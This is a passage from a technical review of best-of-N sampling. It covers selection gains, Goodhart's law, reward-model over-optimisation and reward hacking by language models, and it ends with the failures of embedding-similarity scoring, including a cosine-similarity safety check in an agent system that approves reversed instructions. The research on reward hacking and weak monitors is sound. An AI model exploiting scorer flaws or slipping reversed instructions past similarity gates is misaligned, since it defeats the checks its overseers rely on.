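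$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, \, K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL budget, the furthest that the method may move the distribution. Whichever of the two is scarcer sets the limit.

The proof bounds the gain separately for each. It assumes that true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A rule that picks independently of the rewards has an expected reward equal to the mean. By an inequality from information theory, a shift of K nats can add at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive number $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the same ceiling as Mroueh's.

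The bound from the data is a version of the expected-maximum argument. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and give no information about any others. If a share $p$ of all responses would suit the prompt, only about $2pM$ of the compared ones are relevant on average. Perfect use of the data would only identify the best of these, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. The exact bound in the theorem is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$.

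Aouad and colleagues show that a scorer can come close to these limits by choosing about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing every pair, which takes at most M comparisons. They then pick the best relevant response from the resulting ranking. Using this smaller set roughly halves the logarithm, so for large budgets the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound. The gain grows at the same rate when annotators make random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

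The gain grows very slowly. If data are the constraint, doubling it requires quadrupling the logarithm of the number of comparisons, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to roughly a trillion. The theory also suggests a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$, since exceeding it risks over-optimisation. For best-of-N, this means raising N roughly in proportion to M.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges to supply the "gold" rewards. They had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts and paired the responses into 300,000 comparisons. On between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, they trained smaller reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using Nakano's estimator for values of N up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded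 the highest average gold reward that each trained model reached at any N.

For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, the curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. A curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. Across all settings, which included noisy labels and an alternative to best-of-N, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%.

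These fits rule out growth as fast as $\sqrt{M}$, but they are weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. In the first setting, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the smallest model had noisy labels. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range of M, and each fit uses only ten trained models. With error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ did fit the larger reward models better, by a statistically significant margin. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit of more data may therefore come from more varied prompts.

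The normality assumption seems to matter less. The law fitted well even though the gold rewards for all four prompts the team examined were skewed, with a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

All of this concerns scorers trained on comparisons. The 2022 method used an off-the-shelf embedding model that was not trained on preference data, so its scorer has no way to improve with more comparisons. Setting M to zero in the bound gives a gain of zero, but the theorem assumes that comparisons are the only source of information about quality. The similarity scorer has another source, the critique, which a person wrote after reading the post and the summary, so the bound doesn't show that similarity is useless.

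## When more candidates make the chosen output worse

The formula for the gain assumed that average quality rises linearly with the score. If a scorer is unreliable among the outputs it rates highest, average quality can fall at the highest scores. Increasing N can then raise the chosen output's proxy score while lowering its true quality, which is called over-optimisation.

### Goodhart's law

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why Goodhart's law applies to language models. Under mild optimisation, a high score tends to go with real quality. But strong optimisation reaches outputs unlike those in the scorer's training data, and superficial features can dominate the scores of these unfamiliar outputs.

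*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four variants of Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, scores contain noise, so the highest-scoring output is partly lucky and is worse than its score suggests. In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary outputs breaks down for extreme ones. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range, while very long ones ramble.

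In causal Goodhart, the measured feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information. This is more dangerous in reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pad. Best-of-N only picks among answers the model would write anyway, so the longest may still tend to be the most informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the model manipulates its scorer. Gao's team didn't expect to see this in their experiments because their models were too weak.

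### Measuring the fall

Later work builds on a measurement by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Having people judge the outputs would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the team used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-N with each proxy as the scorer and checked the gold scores of the chosen outputs, which rose at first as N increased and later fell.

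One simple curve fitted the results. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over a random pick is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each proxy. The team chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-N with up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

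The first term, $ad$, closely matches the gain in the ideal case of normal distributions. That gain is $r\,m_N$ standard deviations, where $r$ is the correlation between score and quality. Since $m_N$ is about $1.3d$ for any N between 5 and 60,000, $a$ is roughly $1.3r$. The second term, $bd^2$, is the loss from over-optimisation, which is negligible at first but grows faster than the gain.

The slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$, which is zero at

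$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

Beyond this peak the gain shrinks, and it reaches zero at $d = a/b$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. As an invented example, take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$. The peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which best-of-N reaches with about 147 candidates:

| N | KL (nats) | d | Gain R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 0.92 |
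| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The peak is very broad. Best-of-20 gets 92% of the largest possible gain, and best-of-1,000, though past the peak, still gets 95%. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of N, so choosing an N seven times too large makes little difference. This is the main reason to regard best-of-N as a mild form of optimisation.

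A bad enough scorer removes this protection. If $b$ is 1 instead of 0.25, the peak moves to N = 2, and best-of-7 is already slightly worse than a random pick.

### What larger proxies and more data change

In the experiments, $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and larger proxies generally reached better gold scores. More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

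Repeating the same data didn't help. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686, and those trained on the same comparisons four times averaged 0.684. With 8,000 different comparisons, the loss fell to 0.655.

The size of the model that writes the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

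The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

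The gold model therefore scored the pothole above the sponge, which makes it an imperfect judge too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not capture any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. The setup may also make the proxies look better than they are, because they have the same architecture as the gold model and may share its mistakes, and because their training labels always matched its ranking, whereas human labels are much noisier.

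### Why noise alone isn't enough

Random noise in the scores wastes some of the effort of selection but doesn't have to make quality fall. Suppose that each score is the sum of true quality $X$ and independent noise $Z$, that both are normal, and that the noise averages zero. Gao and colleagues show that an output with score $c$ then has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}\,\big(c - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

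The fraction, called a shrinkage factor, is the share of the winner's above-average score that reflects real quality. It is one half if noise varies as much as quality. It also equals $r^2$, so for a scorer with $r = 0.3$, only 9% of the winner's excess score reflects real quality. Because that excess grows with N, quality also keeps rising, however slowly. Gao's team concluded that the fall they measured must have another cause.

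Errors with heavier tails could be one. Compare a good answer with quality 1 and a bad answer with quality 0 that both receive the score $s$. The good answer needed an error of $s - 1$ to get there, and the bad one needed an error of $s$. The table shows how many times likelier the good answer is to get that score, for three kinds of error with a scale of 1:

| Score $s$ | Normal | Laplace | Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) |
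|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | about $10^{43}$ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

A score of 2 provides similar evidence of quality whether the scorer's errors follow a normal, Laplace or Student's t distribution. With normal errors, a score of 100 is near-certain evidence of quality, because an answer one point worse is much less likely to reach it. With Laplace errors, the probability falls by the same factor for every extra point of error, so any high score is only modest evidence. Student's t distribution has heavy tails, which means that extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. A bad answer is then almost as likely as a good one to get the enormous error needed to score 100, so the score provides almost no evidence of quality.

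Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding results for best-of-N itself, assuming that quality is bounded and that errors don't depend on it. As N grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the maximum with normal errors and levels off somewhere above the average with Laplace errors. More candidates can do harm only with heavy-tailed errors, where the winner's expected quality eventually falls back to the level of a random pick.

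The fall may also come too late to matter. In simulations with t-distributed errors, quality peaked and fell before N = 512 with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually returns to the average.

### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They had a chat model write 16,000 texts, and the scores from one of the reward models, Starling 7B, were close to normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none high enough to matter. Heavy-tailed errors would normally produce heavy-tailed scores, so these models probably don't have them. Kwa's team therefore suggest that the fall in the OpenAI experiments came from errors that depend on quality, though they can't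 rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

Even when all errors are normal and average zero, best-of-N can do harm if the spread of the errors depends on answer quality. Suppose a scorer's errors vary little on good answers but widely on bad ones. The highest scores then go to bad answers that received a large positive error. Gui and colleagues prove that as N grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the quality level where errors are most spread out. If that level is below average, best-of-N eventually does worse than a random pick. Ordinary tests can miss this problem. In one simulation where quality fell, the scorer still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

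Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the damage sets in for problems with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of right answers be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ normal scores is roughly the mean plus $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one when

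$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2 \log n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2 \log n}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n^* = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

This estimate is rough because it ignores how common right answers are, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to the spread of wrong answers' scores. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The turning point comes at about 23 candidates if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.4, and at about 270,000 if it is 1.2. A small difference between two scorers can therefore determine whether over-optimisation appears after a few dozen candidates or never appears in practice.

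*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true reward can change as N increases: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. The paper states as a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once. This is too strong in general, because a scorer that is reliable at middling scores, unreliable at high scores and reliable again at the very top can produce two changes. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker claim, that true reward can't change direction more often as N increases than average quality does as the score rises.

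### Best-of-N compared with reinforcement learning

Gao's team also trained models by reinforcement learning against the same proxies. Gold scores again rose and then fell, but they followed a different curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N both to reach its peak gold score and to pass it, so the team concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods optimise. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

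Researchers often add a penalty on KL divergence to reinforcement learning, to keep the model close to where it started. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model produces outputs with scores above a high threshold $t$ with probability $p$, and a new model does so with probability $c/t$, for some constant $c$. This raises the average score by about $c$, at a KL cost of roughly

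$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{p}$$

With heavy-tailed errors, $p$ shrinks so slowly as $t$ rises that the penalty approaches zero. The new model can therefore reach any average score with almost no penalty, while it writes ordinary text nearly all the time and is no more useful than before. Kwa's team call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They prove that such models exist, but not that training will find one. They also show that if errors and quality are light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no maximum, loosening the penalty lets quality rise without limit.

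These theorems are about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and don't carry over to best-of-N. Kwa and colleagues have a similar pair of results for keeping only outputs that score above a threshold. This is close to best-of-N, which keeps roughly the top 1/N, but the proofs for best-of-N itself are by Gui and colleagues.

Best-of-N can't produce the model in the catastrophic example because it chooses from N ordinary outputs, so no output can become more than N times as likely as before. If one in a million of a model's outputs uses a trick that fools the scorer, best-of-20 will choose such an output at most 0.002% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and could train the model to use the trick regularly.

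Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in reinforcement learning, because no output can then get an enormous score. In best-of-N, however, bounding the scores doesn't change which candidate is chosen as long as the scores stay in the same order.

### How often the fall appears

Recent experiments with real reward models give a mixed picture. Yano and colleagues took 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model, mostly from mathematics and programming, with 10,000 answers for each. With four of the reward models they tested, average accuracy was still rising at the largest N:

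| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All problems, N = 8,192 | Problems with reward hacking, N = 32 | Problems with reward hacking, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Allen AI) | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Accuracy collapsed on some problems, which the average doesn't show. Part of this collapse is a selection effect, since the group includes only problems on which accuracy fell. With N so close to the size of the pool, the result also depends heavily on whether the single top-scoring answer is wrong. Even on these problems, accuracy fell mainly at large N. With the smallest Skywork model, it was 15.8% at both N = 32 and N = 512, and most of the fall came after N = 1,000.

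In about 71% of cases, right answers scored higher on average but wrong answers' scores varied more, which should eventually make accuracy fall as the number of candidates grows. Average accuracy rose anyway, so either the fall usually starts beyond 8,192 candidates or the scores aren't close enough to a normal distribution for the formula to apply.

The chosen output can also start to get worse at a very small N. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions were on the same test of Python programming. With one reward model, Eurus 7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had dropped 5.9 percentage points by N = 32.

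Three others lowered accuracy from the second candidate onwards, and at N = 32 it was between 7.6 and 17.1 points below that of a random pick. One was Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, so size alone does not prevent the problem. Another was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, the type whose scores Kwa's team had found to be light-tailed. The spread of the highest scores was a poor predictor of where limiting N would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy was a good one.

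Noisy training labels are another risk at small N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Dubois and colleagues that best-of-N got worse beyond N = 16 when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Human annotators disagree about a quarter of the time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as N grows when a reward model from the OpenAssistant project chooses the output. They also prove that best-of-N can degrade once N passes a critical value, even if the reward model's average error is small. Because selection can make an output up to N times as likely, the mean squared error among selected outputs can be up to N times that among ordinary outputs. This is a worst case, in which the errors are concentrated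 in the outputs that selection favors.

How well best-of-N performs also depends on the measure of success. Huang and colleagues use average reward, which a few terrible chosen outputs can drag down. Sriraman and Block use win rate, which counts a terrible output as just one loss, and they view plain best-of-N more favourably.

### What this means for similarity to feedback

Nobody appears to have measured how output quality changes with the number of candidates when they are scored by similarity to feedback. Scheurer's team reported results for 20 candidates in 2022, and it is unknown whether quality would have been higher or lower with 5 or 100.

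The 2022 scorer never saw the original post. Gui and colleagues also tested a scorer without the source text, but their result can't be applied to one that simply lacks that text, because they changed the input format too. They had a reward model, Tulu 3 8B, score answers to mathematics problems without showing it the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at N = 256, whereas with the questions there was no clear fall. There was also no clear fall when they kept the usual chat format and only masked the question, so the change of format may have caused much of the damage.

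The similarity scorer gives a copy of the critique a higher score than any genuine revision, and a large enough N would expose this fault. Suppose a model produced such a copy once in every 1,000 candidates. The copy would then win about 2% of the time at N = 20 and about 63% of the time at N = 1,000.

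## The 2023 re-test: similarity does no better than chance

In March 2023, Scheurer and colleagues compared the similarity scorer directly with a random pick. They hired annotators through the data-labelling company Surge AI to write feedback on model-written summaries of Reddit posts, and set aside 200 of the posts for trying out design choices. For each of these posts, the same InstructGPT model as in 2022 used the annotator's feedback to write five revisions, and each scorer chose one. Human evaluators ranked the revisions by quality, and the researchers used the rankings to calculate how often each scorer's choice beat a randomly picked revision.

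In 2022, the team compared chosen and random revisions with the initial summaries and with the human-written ones, but reported no win rate for chosen revisions against random ones. The 2023 test compares the two directly, on twice as many posts and with evaluators from outside the team.

| Scorer | Win rate against a random revision |
|---|---|
| Longest revision | 65.0 ± 2.7% |
| Reward model, 13 billion parameters | 63.3 ± 2.7% |
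| Reward model, 175 billion parameters | 61.8 ± 2.9% |
| Prompted judges, five prompts averaged | 56.0 ± 3.0% |
| Similarity to the feedback | 48.3 ± 3.0% |

Similarity scored 1.7 points below chance, about half a standard error, so the test found no sign that it helps. The prompted judges are one language model answering five differently worded questions about whether a revision follows the feedback. Individually, four of the five prompts scored between 55.0% and 58.0%, and the other scored 50.0%. The average of all five is two standard errors above chance. Both reward models, trained on 5,000 of the annotators' comparisons, scored higher still.

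The best scorer in the table picks the longest revision. If the errors are independent, its lead of 16.7 points over similarity is about four standard errors. The 2023 paper nevertheless says that the averaged judges perform best, presumably because its authors regarded length as a trick that works only for this task. Chen and colleagues reprint the win rates in their 2024 journal article but omit that claim.

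### Why the longest revision won

Annotators labelled each piece of feedback on the initial summaries by type. In the training data, 77% of the feedback concerned coverage, meaning that the summary left out important information. Another 16% concerned accuracy, 5% coherence and 2% something else. The initial summaries averaged 29.3 tokens, while the ideal summaries that annotators wrote for the same posts averaged 41.0. Adding a missing fact usually takes extra words, so a longer revision is more likely to have added it.

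Scheurer's team also gave evaluators a list of six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, with coverage of the post's important information first and brevity fifth. An evaluator who followed the list would usually forgive a few unnecessary words in a summary that included the main facts.

Choosing the longest revision normally rewards padding, but here the model could write at most 48 tokens per revision, only seven more than the average ideal summary. Even the longest of five revisions therefore had little room for filler. The cap kept selection within the range where longer summaries tend to be better, which prevented the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Without the cap, the same rule might have chosen rambling summaries, especially from a larger pool.

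The team's clean-up of the revisions may also have helped. As in 2022, they deleted any sentence that the limit had cut off, which could remove a fact the summary needed. If they measured length after this step, the longest revision was less likely to have lost a sentence.

Given the length result, a scorer that beats a random pick on this task may have learned only to prefer longer summaries. The reward models were trained on thousands of human comparisons but did no better than a rule based only on length. Comparing revisions of equal length would show whether the models had learned anything more, but the team doesn't report such a comparison.

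### How much each scorer knew about quality

No scorer could have won 100% of the time in this test. If the random pick comes from the same five revisions, it coincides with the scorer's choice one time in five, and the result is a tie. A scorer that always finds the best revision therefore reaches only

$$\frac{4}{5} \times 1 + \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{2} = 90\%$$

The published standard errors fit this reading. With 200 posts and no ties, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Ties lower the standard error, and one of 3.0 points implies that about 28% of the comparisons were ties. Identical picks would account for 20% of comparisons, and the other 8% or so would be ties between different revisions that evaluators ranked equal.

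The normal model used earlier for the gain from selection can translate the win rates into correlations between score and quality. With five candidates, a scorer with correlation $r$ raises expected quality by $1.16r$ standard deviations. The difference in quality between two random candidates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so its density at zero is $1/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about 0.28. Multiplying the two gives the approximate rise in the win rate:

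$$W \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1.16\,r}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.5 + 0.33\,r$$

For the win rates in the table, this is within about half a percentage point of the exact answer under the model. It implies a correlation of about 0.45 for length, 0.40 and 0.36 for the two reward models, 0.18 for the prompted judges and −0.05 for similarity.

These correlations are only illustrative, because nobody has checked that scores and quality in this dataset follow a normal distribution. They also measure agreement with the evaluators' rankings, which contain errors. When 17 annotators compared pairs of summaries for ten posts, two annotators agreed 70% of the time on average. Under the same normal model, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59 between two annotators and about 0.77 between one annotator and the annotators' shared perception of quality. If the evaluators were equally noisy, dividing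 by 0.77 would raise the correlation to about 0.59 for length and about 0.24 for the judges, but leave it close to zero for similarity.

The test doesn't rule out a small benefit, although *Imitation learning from Language Feedback* says similarity "does not work anymore" on the more diverse feedback. The win rate was 48.3%, and two standard errors on either side give a range of 42.3% to 54.3%, which corresponds to correlations from about −0.23 to 0.13. At the top of that range, choosing by similarity would improve quality by about 0.15 standard deviations with five candidates and 0.24 with twenty. Distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from chance by two standard errors would have required about 1,800 posts.

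### The team's explanation

Scheurer and colleagues believe similarity did not work in 2023 because the feedback was too diverse. They had written the 2022 feedback themselves, but the 2023 feedback came from 31 annotators who had few restrictions on wording.

However, more than three quarters of the feedback concerned missing content, so it was not especially diverse in subject. Similarity should do best on such feedback, provided that the critic states the missing facts. If diversity was the cause, annotators probably differed in how they expressed the problem. Their instructions gave "This summary does not cover the important parts of the text because" as an acceptable opening, which a critic could complete with the missing facts or with only a description of the kind of information missing. Annotators who found no fault could also praise the summary, and praise does not describe anything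 to add.

The critiques were also much shorter, which may matter as much as their variety. The three 2022 critiques discussed earlier are about 70 to 110 words long, and each makes several points. In 2023, the team asked for only the most important shortcoming, as briefly as possible, and the critiques averaged 20.4 tokens, or perhaps 15 words. Closeness to a brief remark about one fault is a poorer guide to a summary's overall quality than closeness to a long list of missing facts, because the list has more in common with a summary that contains them all.

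Following the feedback also seems to have mattered less for quality in 2023. On a separate set of 500 posts, random revisions written with feedback beat the initial summary 63.9% of the time, and revisions written without it did so 59.4% of the time. The difference was 4.5 points, down from 10.2 in 2022. This may be partly because the model could now guess more of the criticism. Without seeing the feedback, it fixed the main problem in 30.8% of cases, while in the 2022 study such revisions addressed at least one of the critic's points only 15.0% of the time. If feedback adds less to quality, a scorer that measures closeness to feedback has a smaller difference in quality to detect.

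All of this is consistent with the team's explanation but doesn't test it. The team could have partly tested it by using the annotators' labels to compare similarity's win rate on coverage feedback with its win rate on other feedback. A better test would separate critiques that state the missing facts from those that only say that facts are missing. If the wording of the feedback is what matters, similarity should beat a random pick on the first group. Scheurer's team reports neither breakdown.

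### Other differences between the two studies

In an appendix, Scheurer and colleagues list seven differences that could explain why their 2022 and 2023 results differ. The list also covers the fine-tuning results, and some of the differences are irrelevant to a comparison of two revisions of the same summary. For example, the human reference summaries were better in 2023, but that comparison doesn't use them. The team also made the prompted judges its main scorer, which can't explain why similarity failed when they tested it alongside the judges.

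Besides the instructions for writing feedback, the people, posts, sampling settings and prompts could matter. Using independent evaluators removed the risk of bias that came with team members judging the revisions in 2022. The team also raised the nucleus sampling threshold $p$ from 0.9 to 0.95, which should have helped a useful scorer by making the candidates slightly more varied. The 2023 prompt asked for an excellent summary that incorporated the feedback and improved on the original, without putting the feedback first as the 2022 prompt had.

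Chance may explain much of the discrepancy. The 2022 study has no head-to-head win rate, but the Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate. Under that model, a revision that beats the initial summary 67.0% of the time should beat one that does so 60.5% of the time in about 57% of comparisons. The standard error is about 4.6 points if the errors in those two figures are independent. The estimate is 8.7 points above the 2023 result, only about 1.6 standard errors of the difference. A true win rate of 51% would be compatible with both studies, so the 2022 success may have been partly luck.

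### Twenty candidates and five

The team's list omits one change that directly affects selection, the drop from 20 candidates to five. With fewer candidates, the expected maximum score falls from 1.87 to 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain from selection is smaller. But this would shrink a real advantage by only 38%. If similarity's win rate was really about 57% with 20 candidates, it should still have been about 54% with five.

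The five revisions also differed enough for selection to matter, since the longest beat a random one 65% of the time. The similarity scorer chose from the same revisions, so the smaller pool can explain why similarity did less well, but not why it had no advantage at all when other scorers had a clear one.

Over-optimisation is also an unlikely explanation, because best-of-5 is mild selection, with a KL divergence of at most 0.81 nats. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N, the gain returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak. For the gain to return to zero at N = 5, it would have to peak at about 0.20 nats, which corresponds to N = 2.

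Such an early peak is possible, as Gui and colleagues found with one reward model on programming problems. But if the similarity scorer had that fault in general, choosing from 20 candidates in 2022 should have given worse revisions than a random pick, and the measured difference favoured the scorer's choices. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the 2022 feedback was different. The simplest explanation of the 2023 result is still that the similarity score contained little or no information about quality for this feedback. Drawing fewer candidates can limit over-optimisation, but it wouldn't make such a score more informative.

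## What embedding similarity fails to register

Similarity to the feedback is a sensible guide to a revision's quality when the critic states a missing fact, but not for other kinds of advice. In 2023, after choosing revisions by similarity did no better than choosing at random, Scheurer and colleagues acknowledged that the method assumes good revisions are close in meaning to the feedback, which isn't true of every task or form of feedback.

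### From "mention this" to "remove this"

A critic who wants something removed usually has to name it, so the critique contains what a good revision should leave out. In the "committed boyfriend" example, the chosen revision leaves out "committed", as the critic asked, and 29 of its 40 words also occur in the critique. Putting "committed" back before "boyfriend" changes the count to 30 of 41, which is a slightly higher share. A scorer that measured shared wording would therefore rank the revision higher with the unwanted word than without it.

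An embedding captures more than word counts, and a good enough one might capture that "remove" reverses the role of the word after it. The example doesn't show whether the 2022 embeddings did, because the randomly picked revision also followed the critic's request on this point. The critic's other requests were mostly for additions, which a similarity-based scorer is better suited to judge.

Embedding similarity can also miss whether a revision makes a correction. Suppose the critic writes that the couple have been together for four months, not four years. The critique contains both durations, so a revision can resemble it by stating either one. If the critic writes only that the duration is wrong, the critique contains neither, and the score doesn't help choose between them.

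The comment that a summary is too long shares no subject matter with any summary, whatever its length. Praise poses a further problem because the best response is to leave the text alone. With such feedback, differences in score among the revisions come from incidental features, such as whether a revision refers to "the author" as critics do.

The score also doesn't depend on the original post, so it can't be used to detect invented details. A revision might add that the boyfriend has since apologised, which the post doesn't say. This makes the revision slightly less similar to the critique, but so would a true detail that the critic didn't mention. If the critic misread the post, a revision that copies the mistake will tend to score higher than one that gets the facts right.

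### Negation and small changes of fact

How much this matters depends on how well embeddings register a word like "not" or a changed fact. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested ten models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the original was closer to its negation or to the other sentence. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, which are roughly equivalent in meaning, the negation was closer 51.57% of the time. For near-paraphrases rated above 0.8, it was still closer about 23% of the time.

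One of the originals was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated its similarity to a reworded headline about a polar bear study at 0.96. Of the nine models that Cao lists for this example, eight placed the original closer to its negation than to the reworded headline, and the ninth gave both a cosine of 0.95.

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested whether embedding similarity follows wording or facts. Each test item consisted of a passage, a near-copy with one fact changed (such as a magnesium surface becoming a beryllium surface) and a much longer rewrite that kept all the facts. Across 8,327 items, an embedding model with 80 million parameters placed the passage closer to the false near-copy than to the faithful rewrite 99.58% of the time. The average cosine similarity to the passage was 0.99 for the near-copies and 0.83 for the rewrites. After Adeola trained the model on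 tens of thousands of similar items, it still placed the near-copy closer about 71% of the time.

Length explains part of that result, since the rewrites averaged about five times as many words as the originals. The near-copy's average lead was 0.12 for the quarter of rewrites that expanded the text least, and 0.22 for the quarter that expanded it most. So the cosine responds to length only through the difference in length between two texts. A critic's remark that a summary is too long is itself short, so it might slightly favour shorter revisions, but a remark that the summary is too short would presumably favour them just as much.

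Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check from a working AI agent system. The check raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between a rewritten instruction and the original falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that broke the original meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.96. It also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites. Changing the threshold would hardly have helped, because even one tuned on the test data reached a balanced accuracy of only about 57%, where guessing gives 50%.

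Frias traces the failure to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully in fresh language replaces most of the words. In Frias's examples, word overlap (the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both) averaged about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for faithful restatements. A score that mostly follows wording therefore ranks reversals above faithful restatements.

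When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equally high overlap, the two strongest embedding models did much better. A randomly chosen paraphrase outscored a randomly chosen reversal 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and task. These figures are rough because each group contained only ten pairs, but they suggest that good embeddings register reversals when differences in wording don't outweigh them. The model used in the safety check had more trouble with subtler changes, and did worst when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed, errors that a critic might point out in a summary.

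Other evidence suggests that embeddings contain more information about negation than the cosine uses. On a standard set of sentence pairs, Adeola's original model gave an average cosine of 0.52 for pairs in which one sentence followed from the other and 0.30 for contradictions. The contradictions may have scored lower because many of them described a different scene and so also changed the wording. A simple classifier given both embeddings, rather than only their cosine, distinguished the two relationships 87% of the time.

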